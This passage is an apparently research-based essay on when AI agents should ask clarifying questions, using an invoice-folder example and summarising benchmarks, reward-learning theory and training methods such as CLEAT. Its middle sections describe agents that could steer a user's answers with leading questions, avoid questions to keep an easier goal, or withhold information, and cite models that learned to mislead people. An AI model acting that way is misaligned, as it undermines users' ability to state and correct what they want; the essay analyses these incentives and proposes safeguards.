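A request that the teacher misreads may be worse than no request. In Chao and colleagues' pilot, the robot Simon made requests by pointing at a shape, looking towards a possible replacement and lighting its ears in the replacement's colour. One teacher thought red ears meant that Simon was angry. The five teachers who misread the requests took an average of 32 minutes to finish, compared with 22 minutes for the other four. About 30% of their examples taught Simon nothing, compared with 16% for the two teachers who saw no requests. Chao and colleagues suspect that the gestures gave people false ideas about what the robot knew and discouraged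 them from working through the shapes systematically. The pilot was too small to confirm this, but it suggests that a designer should explain such signals before the lesson.

### Questions saved up

An agent can also collect its questions and ask them together. Suppose we score the burden on the teacher as 1 point for each answer and 2 for each return to her work. Four separate questions would total 12 points, while four asked together would total 6, because she has to find her place only once. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, since longer interruptions seem to make people more likely to lose their place.

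While the agent waits to ask, it may build later steps on a misreading of an earlier one, and the teacher may forget what she said. The agent may also ask about things that no longer matter. If it asks "Archive or delete?" and "Which archive drive?" together, a teacher who wants the files deleted doesn't need the second question.

Wang and colleagues note that people often check on agents for a while and answer several questions at once, which their model doesn't cover. They expect that agents would then need to have questions ready when the person arrives. In Cakmak and colleagues' experiment, teachers who had to invite Simon's questions sometimes forgot to, which made the lesson much like one with no questions. An agent that saves its questions for an invitation therefore needs a way to show that it has some, such as a small counter on the screen.

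### Stated assumptions

Instead of asking a question, the agent can state its assumption and let the teacher object. She can read "I'm taking 'clear' to mean delete" in a moment, and she doesn't need to reply if the assumption is right. The drawback is that the agent can't be sure what her silence means.

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that she meant delete, and that she would object to a wrong assumption half the time and never to a right one. If she says nothing, the probability that she meant delete rises to

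$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2\times0.5}\approx0.89$$

With the earlier figures, the agent needs to be more than 94% sure before it deletes the files, and the teacher's silence doesn't make it that sure. Her silence would be enough only if she were at least 76% likely to object to a mistake.

The teacher is least likely to object to an assumption when she is busy, which is also when the agent has most reason to state one instead of asking a question. When someone who was typing or talking didn't answer a BusyBody window, Horvitz and colleagues took that as a sign that the person was busy. The office agent should likewise treat an unanswered message about the folder as a sign that the teacher is busy, and leave the files where they are.

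## Whether the teacher's answer settles the matter

After the teacher replies, the agent still has to interpret her answer. The earlier estimate that a question about the folder is worth 4.8 points depends on the teacher always answering correctly and the agent always understanding her. She may answer less reliably when the agent interrupts a lesson to ask.

### One wrong answer in ten

Suppose the figures are the same, with the agent 80% sure that the teacher meant "delete", but after asking her it ends up with the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever she wants. She may have misheard the question or said the wrong word, or the agent may have misread her reply.

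| What she wants | What the agent hears | Probability | What it does | Worth | Probability × worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | "Delete" | 0.72 | Deletes | 10 | 7.20 |
| Delete | "Archive" | 0.08 | Archives | 4 | 0.32 |
| Archive | "Archive" | 0.18 | Archives | 10 | 1.80 |
| Archive | "Delete" | 0.02 | Deletes | −90 | −1.80 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | | **7.52** |

If the teacher answers "delete", the agent becomes about 97% sure (0.72/0.74) that she wants the files deleted. It needs 94% to act, so it deletes them. Asking raises its expected result from 5.2 points, for archiving without asking, to 7.52, a gain of 2.32 points instead of 4.8.

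Most of the lost value comes from the wrong deletion, which happens only one time in fifty but accounts for 2 of the 2.48 points lost. If the agent gets the wrong answer with probability $e$ and acts on what it hears, the value of asking is

$$(10-24.8e)-5.2=4.8-24.8e$$

Each extra percentage point of error in the teacher's answers therefore removes about a quarter of a point from the value of asking. At an error rate of about 19%, asking has no value. Above that rate, the agent should archive the files whatever the teacher answers, so it has no reason to ask. When one mistake would be very harmful, a small error rate in the answers can remove much of a question's value.

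An agent that takes every answer at face value, deleting whenever it hears "delete", averages 2.56 if 30% of the answers are wrong. That is about half of what it would get by never asking.

Asking again can recover some of the value, but only if the first answer the agent hears is "delete". If it hears "archive", it would archive the files whatever the teacher said next. After "delete", a second question with the same error rate is worth another 1.85 points if the two errors are independent. But a teacher who misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again, so the agent should change the wording and name the consequence: "That will permanently remove 212 invoices. Is that right?"

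### Misread questions and unmade decisions

The 10% figure is invented, and the true rate must vary widely with how the agent asks. In the pilot with the robot Simon, five of the seven teachers who saw its requests misread them. The engineer in Schegloff's hurricane recording gave a sensible answer to a different question from the one asked.

The case is harder when the teacher hasn't decided what she wants. The calculation assumes that she already has an intent, which her answer reports with some noise. If she has never thought about whether anyone needs last month's invoices, she has no intent to report yet, and it makes no sense to call her answer 90% reliable. She may reply "delete, I suppose" because the agent is waiting, and regret it when auditors ask for the invoices.

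Such a teacher needs information to help her decide. The agent could say, "The auditors may ask for these files until June. Should I archive them or delete them?" It could also archive the files for now and let her decide later.

### Simulated users who change their minds

Tests of clarifying questions usually assume that the user is an *oracle*, someone who always conveys a fixed intent accurately and in full. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark without that assumption. They took tasks from a simulated online shop and from retail and airline customer service, and split each task into separate requirements. They then had a language model rewrite the user's request to introduce one of eleven kinds of fault, such as a missing requirement, a wrong value or a false assumption.

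In one case, changing a request for jeans under $20 to one for jeans within the user's budget raised the number of matching products from 14 to 25. Zhang and colleagues kept a rewritten request only if two language models independently identified the same fault and running both versions of the task confirmed the fault's expected effect.

The simulated user starts with 10 points of patience by default. A question uses 2 and a rejected proposal uses 4. The user can also change its intent without announcing it, either as its patience runs down or because the agent asked about something the user might reconsider. By default, such a question has a 20% chance of triggering a change. The user answers before changing its mind, so a true answer can be out of date by the agent's next move.

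Zhang and colleagues compared an agent that never asked with seven published ways of asking. They also built three agents, the most elaborate of which is in the last row. Scores are out of 100.

| Method | How it approaches questions | Shop | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Ask | Never asks | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Just Ask | Asks freely when the request seems insufficient | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
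| AT-CoT | Identifies the type of ambiguity first | 54.5 | 66.2 | 55.3 |
| Belief Graph | Tracks linked beliefs about parts of the intent | 45.6 | 62.3 | 51.1 |
| ProductAgent | Asks what best separates the remaining candidates | 53.2 | 70.2 | 56.4 |
| SAGE | Weighs uncertainty about each task detail against the cost of asking | 54.8 | 69.7 | 58.2 |
| BED-LLM | Seeks the most informative question | 56.0 | 70.2 | 59.0 |
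| CTA | Compares the costs of asking and of acting while unsure | 53.2 | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | Records requirements, checks proposals against them and reuses questions that worked | 58.0 | 71.4 | 59.5 |

Asking helped far more in retail than in the shop, where Belief Graph scored about seven points lower than an agent that asked nothing. The airline scores varied by several points between runs, so the small differences there mean little.

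Zhang and colleagues also tested three of these methods without changes of intent. The requests still contained faults, so the drops below come only from changing intent.

| Method | Shop, fixed → changing | Retail, fixed → changing | Airline, fixed → changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Ask | 61.6 → 52.5 (−9.1) | 73.4 → 49.9 (−23.5) | 56.9 → 46.6 (−10.3) |
| Just Ask | 62.5 → 54.8 (−7.7) | 86.9 → 67.6 (−19.3) | 62.5 → 55.3 (−7.2) |
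| Self-Evolving Playbook | 62.7 → 58.0 (−4.7) | 86.4 → 71.4 (−15.0) | 63.1 → 59.5 (−3.6) |

When Just Ask failed in retail after a change that affected the right outcome, 72% of its final attempts would have satisfied the intent the user had just abandoned, compared with 8% in the shop. An agent should therefore check again before doing something permanent if much has happened since the teacher answered, even if it understood her perfectly at the time.

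The result also depends on who answers. On the same retail tasks, Just Ask scored 77.3 with a "dependent" user and 41.3 with an "avoidant" one. The dependent user reveals two requirements per answer and often volunteers more, while the avoidant user declines half of the questions it could answer. The two users also differ in patience and in how they change their minds, so the refusals explain only part of the gap.

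Well-aimed questions did not guarantee useful answers. When Zhang and colleagues put four faults in each shop request instead of one, the share of Just Ask's questions that concerned something still hidden rose from 36% to 63%. But it recovered everything hidden in 25% of conversations, down from 34%.

The designers chose how often the users change their minds, so these drops don't show how much real changes of mind would matter. The simulated users are also built to answer truthfully whenever they answer, so the benchmark is a poor guide to what happens when one answer in ten is wrong. Zhang and colleagues did examine 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent platform. Among those on which two language-model judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user said and what they wanted.

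### What a correction can reveal

A teacher's correction can reveal possibilities the agent would never have asked about. In *SECURE*, Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues (2025) designed a robot learner that uses both questions and corrections. In their example, a user tells the robot to put the two Granny Smith apples in a basket, but the robot has never come across the term "Granny Smith".

Before it starts, the robot can ask the user to point out what a phrase refers to, as in "show me a granny smith". It weighs the expected information gain against the user's effort, which rises with the number of objects to point at and the number of terms in the phrase. Its questions can use only descriptive words from the instruction, so it can't ask about a variety of apple that the instruction doesn't mention.

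Suppose the robot then picks up the wrong apple and the user says, "No. This is a golden delicious." The robot takes the statement as true, which adds a category it didn't know existed. It also infers that picking up this apple was not part of a good plan, and therefore that the apple is not a Granny Smith. If it announces that it has finished and the user replies, "No. This is a granny smith," it infers that at least one Granny Smith is still outside the basket.

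Rubavicius and colleagues say such feedback exposes beliefs about which the robot was "confident but wrong". In tests with simulated blocks and real apples, their robot learned from less data than versions that didn't hold these conversations or draw the logical consequences.

The office agent could learn in the same way. Suppose it archives a credit note along with the invoices, and the teacher says, "No, that's a credit note." If the agent had only distinguished invoices from everything else, it would have had no reason to ask about credit notes. It might have learned the same thing by asking an open question, such as "Does anything in here need different treatment?", but only if she had thought of credit notes at that moment, whereas seeing one in the wrong place reminds her of them.

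The method assumes that the teacher's correction is true and that the agent made a mistake. Both assumptions were false when the teacher objected to the agent opening the delete menu, because the agent had no plan to delete anything. An agent that inferred an error from her objection would give up a correct plan. The agent should therefore check what the teacher thought it was doing before it revises a belief.

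### Questions that shape the answer

The wording of a question can also influence the teacher's answer. If the agent asks "Archive or delete?", a busy teacher may pick one without noticing that she could also have the files moved to the finance team's folder. Asking "Shall I get rid of these old files?" steers her more strongly, because it recommends deleting them.

Whether an agent has a reason to ask leading questions depends on what it is rewarded for. Suppose the teacher would agree to this wording 99% of the time if she wanted the files deleted, and 60% of the time if she wanted them archived but was too busy to think about it. She would then say "yes" 91% of the time, so an agent rewarded for her agreement would have a reason to ask. The question would be useless to an agent rewarded for doing what she wanted, because a "yes" would raise its confidence that she wanted deletion only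 from 80% to 87%. It needs 94% to delete the files, so it would archive them whatever she said.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn what to aim for while they are already pursuing it. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier way to earn a reward, worth 10 compared with 1 for medicine. What asking does depends on the parents:

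- If they are sure to agree, the child can only discover the answer. The process is *uninfluenceable*, because facts outside the child's control fix the goal.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is *riggable*. The child picks a career by picking a parent.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is *unriggable* but still influenceable. The chance of each career is 50% whichever parent the child asks, but the choice of parent can still change the answer.

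In general, a process is unriggable if the average goal the agent will end up with is the same whatever it does. If $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\bar R(h)$ is the average reward function it would hold after $h$, then

$$\sum_h \Pr(h\mid\pi)\,\bar R(h)$$

must not depend on $\pi$, and this must remain true from every point in the history onwards.

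Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid, where an agent could walk to either parent and then collect money or a stethoscope. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared a standard agent with one whose goal was fixed as whatever the mother would say.

| What the agent expects | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own measure | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the fixed-goal agent |
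|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each may say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent makes a detour to hear an answer it could already predict, because only the spoken answer counts. In the second, it avoids a question because the answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. An office agent with the same flaw might not ask about the folder if it expected the teacher to choose the slower option, so an agent can influence the outcome by staying silent as well as by asking leading questions.

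Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is rewarded when a user enters the correct password, which gives it an incentive to reveal the password while asking for it. A leading question similarly prompts the teacher to give the approval that the agent is seeking.

These results hold only if the agent pursues whatever goal it will end up with, treats the teacher's answers as settling that goal, and can predict how its own choices affect those answers. An agent has no such incentive to influence her answer if it treats her intent as already fixed and her answer as evidence of that intent, affected by how the question is worded. This safeguard is weakest when the teacher hasn't decided what she wants, because her answer may then create the intent.

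One remedy is to define the agent's goal by what would have happened under a standard policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to pursue whatever goal people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing about what they would have written by doing so.

In the office example, a designer could define the agent's goal as what the teacher would say after hearing the relevant facts and a neutral question. If the goal were instead what she would want had the agent said nothing, telling her about the auditors could never change it, even though she would want it to change.

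Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so this remedy requires designers to define a great deal carefully in advance. It also requires the agent to estimate an answer that nobody gave. Using fixed wording for questions about permanent actions is cruder but easier to check.

### Withholding information from the teacher

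Even an agent that wants exactly what its teacher wants may have a reason to control what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) analysed assistance games in which neither party sees everything. They define *interference* as taking an action that gives the human less information about the world than another available action with the same effects and immediate reward. They found three incentives for an assistant to interfere.

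The assistant may interfere to convey something it knows. Suppose the agent shows only the 40 files that it has reason to think the teacher might want to keep, and hides the other 172. She sees less of the folder, but if she knows how the agent chooses, she can learn something from the selection that she couldn't have seen for herself. Emmons and colleagues prove that such interference can be optimal even when the human also acts optimally. They also prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy instead of its separate actions. In this example, the agent could show all 212 files and mark the 40.

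The assistant may also hide information to learn what the human prefers, if she chooses only by immediate results. For example, a teacher who sees a warning that the archive drive is nearly full may delete files she would normally prefer to keep. If the assistant hid the warning, the teacher's choice would reveal more about her preferences. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the human acts optimally or can tell the assistant what she prefers. This favours asking questions, since the assistant doesn't need to test a teacher secretly if she can answer.

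The assistant's remaining incentive to leave out information comes from human error. Emmons and colleagues use the *Boltzmann model*, in which a person chooses an option of value $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$. Better options are more likely to be chosen, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. If full information makes the person choose badly more often, the assistant can gain by leaving some of it out.

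The same model also predicts when listing fewer options in a question helps. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.3 and that the teacher has six options, one worth 10 and five worth 4. Given all six, she picks the best 55% of the time, for an average of 7.3. Given the best and one other, she picks the best 86% of the time, for an average of 9.1. But if the agent leaves out the best option, she gets 4. The two-item list is better only if it is at least 64% likely to include the best option. Adding "or something else?" would guard against leaving out the best option, but it would also give her more to consider.

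Emmons and colleagues prefer "interference" to "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can take it into account. The interference leaves her less certain, but her probabilities are still accurate. An office worker who assumes that the two options on her screen are the only ones can't make this adjustment, so her probabilities may be inaccurate.

Their results also concern an assistant that shares the human's goal, but training may not produce such an assistant. They cite experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which optimizing for human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

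### Saying "I understand" too soon

When the agent says "I'm clear on the export", the teacher may leave out something the agent still needs to hear. This is more likely if the agent is overconfident.

Suppose the rest of the teacher's explanation would take time worth 2 points and would reveal any mistake, and that a wrong export loses 40 points. An agent that is right 97% of the time when it makes this claim gains an average of 2 − 0.03 × 40 = 0.8 points by speaking up. If it reports the same confidence but is right only 90% of the time, it loses an average of 2 points. The break-even point is 95%, so even modest overconfidence can make the interruption harmful.

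Success on earlier tasks is weak evidence that the agent has understood. In Zhang and colleagues' shop, Just Ask averaged about 51 points in conversations where the user had left something out. About 31 of those points came from conversations where the agent never learned everything the user had left out, so it had partly guessed. An office agent that exported one ledger correctly may also have chosen the right file format by luck.

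Teachers have ways to check. In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021) watched ten people teach a simulated robot to build walls from blocks. The participants knew that a researcher was playing the robot. The researcher followed a script in which the robot learned from a single example and then announced, "I have learned the concept."

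Some teachers provided more than the script required. One showed several different walls, and another pointed out that not all blocks are cubes. Teachers also tested the robot or asked it to describe or demonstrate what it had learned. But the participants had come to teach, while an office worker at the end of the month may accept what the agent says and move on.

The agent can make its claim easier to check by saying what it has understood: "I export the ledger as a spreadsheet, with all the columns, and send it to finance." If finance wants a different format this month, the teacher can then correct that detail.

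## How language-model agents ask, and how they are trained to

An agent that calculates whether to interrupt needs a belief, a table of payoffs and an estimate of how reliable the teacher's answers are. Agents built on language models usually have none of these written down. They ask when their training and instructions have made asking likely. Researchers test the fifth premise, that an agent can tell when an interruption is worth making, on these agents by leaving something out of an instruction. They check whether the agent notices, when it asks, and whether it also asks when nothing is missing.

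### Instructions with a piece missing

Much of this research uses software tasks, because researchers can check a program by running it. They usually start with a complete task and make part of it vague. *ClarEval* (2026), for example, changes "Find the shortest palindrome that starts with the given string" to a request for a function that finds a palindrome using the string. The new request omits that the palindrome must be the shortest possible and must start with the string.

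*ClarEval* also tells its agents, in their standing instructions, to ask if a task is ambiguous or lacks critical details. A good score therefore shows that an agent can find ambiguities and missing details when told to look for them. An office worker is unlikely to give her agent that hint, because she doesn't know that "clear" has two meanings.

The tests in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) are closer to the shared-folder problem. They cover 69 families of tasks in running software systems, all based on real incidents. Within each family, the researchers varied how clear the instruction was, how clearly it identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do, while keeping the safe action the same. When an agent did not act, they recorded whether it had asked a question, refused, put the task off or returned nothing.

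In a test of five configurations of widely used coding agents, unclear targets accounted for most of the cases in which an agent acted on the wrong thing. Signs of how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect, though an agent that accurately estimated the value of asking would respond strongly to them. People who rated imaginary mistakes in a study by Tsvilodub and colleagues also responded weakly to the stakes.

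A benchmark made up only of incomplete tasks would give a high score to an agent that always asked questions. *CONTRA* (2026) includes 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, and lets the agent ask up to five questions about each. It defines *precision* as the share of all questions that match something the task left out. Suppose an agent asks 500 questions about the incomplete tasks, of which 300 match, and 100 about the complete ones. Its precision is 300/600, or 50%. Without the complete tasks, it would be 60%. The penalty for needless questions depends on the mix of tasks, and only 16% of the tasks in *CONTRA* are complete. Users who usually give complete instructions would therefore find the agent more annoying than you would expect from its precision.

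*CONTRA* compares its method with several others, including ClarifyGPT. To find gaps that matter in an instruction, ClarifyGPT writes several programs from it, runs them on the same inputs and asks about the differences in what they do. An office agent could similarly draft its plan several times and ask about the folder if some drafts archived the files and others deleted them. It would still miss a meaning that appeared in none of its drafts.

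Users may also be unable to answer a question about something important. Someone who reports a software fault knows what went wrong on her screen, but she may not know which part of the code to change. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore examines what makes a question answerable as well as relevant. It also warns that extra questions can add irrelevant or unusable material to the text the model works from, which offsets what the model learns.

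### How long an answer stays useful

An agent that notices a gap still has to decide when to ask. In the earlier folder example, waiting for the teacher's next sentence seemed better than asking at once, as long as nothing irreversible happened in the meantime. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much less useful an answer becomes when it arrives later in a long task.

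They took 84 incomplete tasks of three kinds. MCP-Atlas tasks are short and use software tools, TheAgentCompany tasks involve office work on a simulated company's systems, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks involve repairing real code. The researchers sorted the missing information into four types:

- the *goal*, such as whether the user wants the result as a CSV file;
- an *input*, such as which folder holds the data;
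- a *constraint*, such as which months to include;
- the *context*, meaning background knowledge about the field or the user's situation.

They expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent took more actions that depended on the missing detail. If $C(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions up to point $t$ that depend on it, their model is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(t)\le \mathrm{VoI}(0)\,(1-C(t))$$

The model assumes that an agent can't undo its actions. Once the agent has taken half of the actions that depend on a detail by guessing, an answer can add at most half the value it would have added at the start. Nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal, so the researchers expected goal information to lose its value fastest.

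Gulati and colleagues switched off the agent's ability to ask and supplied the missing information themselves, so that they could study the timing of an answer separately from the agent's skill at asking. They counted how many actions each model took, on average, when it had the complete instruction. If the average was 20, "30% of the way through" meant after six actions. At that point they inserted a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." Each model tried each task three times under every condition, and the score is the chance that at least one of the three attempts succeeded. Success rates for a single run would be lower.

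The table shows the results for the combinations with the most to tell, as percentages:

| Tasks and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Tool use, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Code repair, goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Code repair, input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
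| Code repair, constraint | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| Office work, goal | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Office work, input | 19 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 29 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal at the start raised the success rate from 40% to 80%. An answer 10% of the way through a task kept nearly all of that benefit, but an answer at 30% kept only a quarter. The tasks took between six and 20 actions, so most of the benefit disappeared within the first six actions. In one task, the user wanted a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but without further information the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned halfway through that she wanted CSV, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions.

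Input information lost its value more gradually. A model that didn't know which table held the customer records could list the tables and look, which also taught it about the database. Waiting to ask does less harm when the agent can find the missing detail itself.

Gulati and colleagues write in their summary that an answer arriving after the midpoint of a task leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Their results support this only in some cases, most clearly for answers about inputs in tool use, where agents that got the answer 90% of the way through the task succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never got it. In code repair, an answer at 90% still raised success by 12 to 25 percentage points for goals, inputs and constraints. One likely reason is that an agent can rewrite faulty code, whereas in the model it can't undo its actions.

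Each code-repair figure in the table is based on only 21 to 31 combinations of a task and a model. Some scores are higher with a late answer than with a complete instruction, which is probably noise. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found a significant benefit only for goals and constraints whose absence made the task fail, and only up to 30% of the way through the task. They had too few tasks to draw firm conclusions about background context.

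Late answers also waste work. In the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would have skipped rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. The 22% overstates the waste, since some of those actions were useful exploration. Late answers can cause mistakes too. In a budget-report task, the models learned halfway through that the figures should be in thousands, and some made rounding errors when converting what they had already written.

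### When the agents asked

In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues gave three of the models a way to ask questions. Each model completed 100 sessions drawn from seven office tasks, and a simulated user answered with exactly the missing information. The agents' instructions warned that the task "may be missing critical information" and told them to ask for it, so they did not have to think of asking on their own.

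GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, always exactly once, and on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. That is striking given the instruction, although the 100 sessions covered only seven tasks and so amount to far fewer than 100 separate tests. All three models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

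Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. For questions about goals, this seems right in principle, since an agent could ask in its first few actions. But the evidence for a narrow window for asking comes mainly from the short tool-use tasks. The agents asked their questions during office tasks, where when they learned the goal made no reliable difference.

They also call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but its 52% rate of asking doesn't show that it asked too often, because every task lacked something. Their better evidence is an earlier finding they cite, that GPT-5.2's questions were the least efficient on LHAW, the larger set of tasks from which they drew their own.

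Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, and the researchers suggest that the quality of questions may matter more than their number. This is puzzling because they describe GPT-5.2 as asking specific questions, such as whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter, and Claude as asking broader ones about format. Claude may simply have been better at the tasks.

More reasoning doesn't reliably lead to more questions either, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found with GPT-5.4-mini.

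### What developers ask for and what users meet

Developers want their models to ask. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an example much like the folder one, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to the rule that a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does.

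In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists an earlier guideline: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". It covers both asking the user a question and the less demanding alternative of telling the user what the agent has assumed. The hard part is judging when a question is appropriate, and the guideline doesn't quantify the demand on the user's attention.

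The best evidence from real users comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask when a task is ambiguous, and takes the pattern as a sign that they have some sense of their own uncertainty. Anthropic adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

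Anthropic also used Claude to sort the reasons why work stopped. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
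| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were plainly clarifying questions. Some of the stops to offer a choice between approaches may also have concerned what the user meant, but an agent can request access or approval even when it has understood the user perfectly. Users supplied context or a correction in about a third of their interruptions. A question from the agent might have prevented some of these interruptions, but in other cases correcting the agent may have taken less effort than answering a question.

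Experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often. Users with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work it does between two user messages, and more experienced users stopped it in about 9%. Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let it act without approving each step rose from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic infers that users moved from checking every action to watching and stepping in. This change may keep them from approving requests out of habit, but it also means that Claude Code can act on a misreading before anyone notices it.

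An agent can take many actions based on a misunderstanding before the user's next message. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to around ten actions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. In the tool-use tasks of the timing experiment, an answer about the goal lost most of its value within six actions. The actions in the two studies aren't strictly comparable, but an agent that is unsure of the goal would do well to ask before it starts.

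A message from a novice in the subject led the agent to take about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. Anthropic's program classified users as experts partly by how precisely they gave directions and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Novices therefore probably leave more gaps for the agent to ask about, and they may also be less able to answer its questions.

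### Judging one reply at a time

*Preference training*, a common way to train language models, may discourage questions. People compare possible replies to the same message, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If they don't see how the conversation would continue after each reply, they can judge what a direct answer offers but not what a question would lead to.

Suppose a user asks for help clearing a folder, and the model can guess what she means or ask. A guess is right 60% of the time. Raters give a right guess 10 points, a wrong guess 2, and a question 5, because a question hasn't helped her yet. Once she answers the question, the model's next reply would earn 9.

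| What the model does | Score for this reply | Score for where the conversation ends |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Ask | 5 | 9 |

The model learns to guess, although a question would have helped the user more. A rater who thinks of only one meaning of the request may mark the question down further, because she sees no reason for it.

This is an argument about incentives, and the low rates of asking in the experiments don't prove that those incentives cause them. A model that never asks and one that asks in half its sessions may both have learned from people's preferences, so other parts of their training must matter too.

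One remedy is to judge a reply by what follows it. Huang and colleagues, who developed CLEAT, describe two earlier methods of this kind. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) simulated the next turns of a conversation and used them to decide which reply the model should learn to prefer. CollabLLM (2025) includes later turns in the reward for a reply. Either method could reward the question in the example for leading to the better ending.

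Rewarding everything an agent does before a good outcome also rewards unnecessary questions. If the agent scores 9 after asking a question but would have scored 9 without it, the question added nothing and took some of the user's time. Huang and colleagues built CLEAT to measure what the question itself added.

### How CLEAT learns what a question adds

CLEAT trains two things together. One is the agent, a language model that does the task and can ask questions. The other is a *controller*, a small network that predicts how much a particular question would improve the result. At a point $h$ in a conversation, Huang and colleagues define the value of asking about $z$ as

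$$g(h,z)=Q(h,z)-V(h)$$

where $Q$ is the average score with an added question about $z$, and $V$ is the average score without it. The training repeats these steps:

1. *List what the agent could ask about.* A fixed program or model proposes up to six pieces of missing information, such as a travel date or a budget.
2. *Pick two of them.* The controller's predictions influence the first choice. The second ignores those predictions, so that the agent also tries questions the controller may have undervalued.
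3. *Play out the conversation five times.* CLEAT runs two continuations without an added question, two with the first question and one with the second. The simulated user has the same hidden goal every time.
4. *Subtract.* The average score with a question, minus the average score without one, is an estimate of what that question added.
5. *Update both parts.* The controller learns to predict these differences. The agent learns from how each continuation scored relative to those without an added question.

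Suppose the agent is booking a flight, and a continuation scores 1 if it ends well and 0 if it doesn't. Without an added question, two continuations score 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. After a question about when the user has to arrive, both score 1, so that question's estimated value is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. After a question about her favourite airline, the average is 0, so that question's estimated value is −0.5.

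One such comparison is weak evidence. If every continuation had an even chance of success whatever the agent asked, the first estimate would still have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the controller has to find the pattern across many comparisons. CLEAT makes 16 in each round and updates the agent up to 120 times, which gives at most 9,600 continuations in the main part of training.

The controller nudges the choice of question without dictating it. Let $p(z)$ be the agent's own tendency to ask about $z$, adjusted slightly so that every question stays possible, and let $f(h,z)$ be the controller's prediction. CLEAT picks the first question with probability proportional to

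$$p(z)\,e^{\beta f(h,z)}$$

Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of trying a question about the airline, 30% for the arrival time and 10% for the seat, and the controller predicts a gain of 0.5 for the arrival question and none for the others. The chance of trying the arrival question then rises from 30% to 41%.

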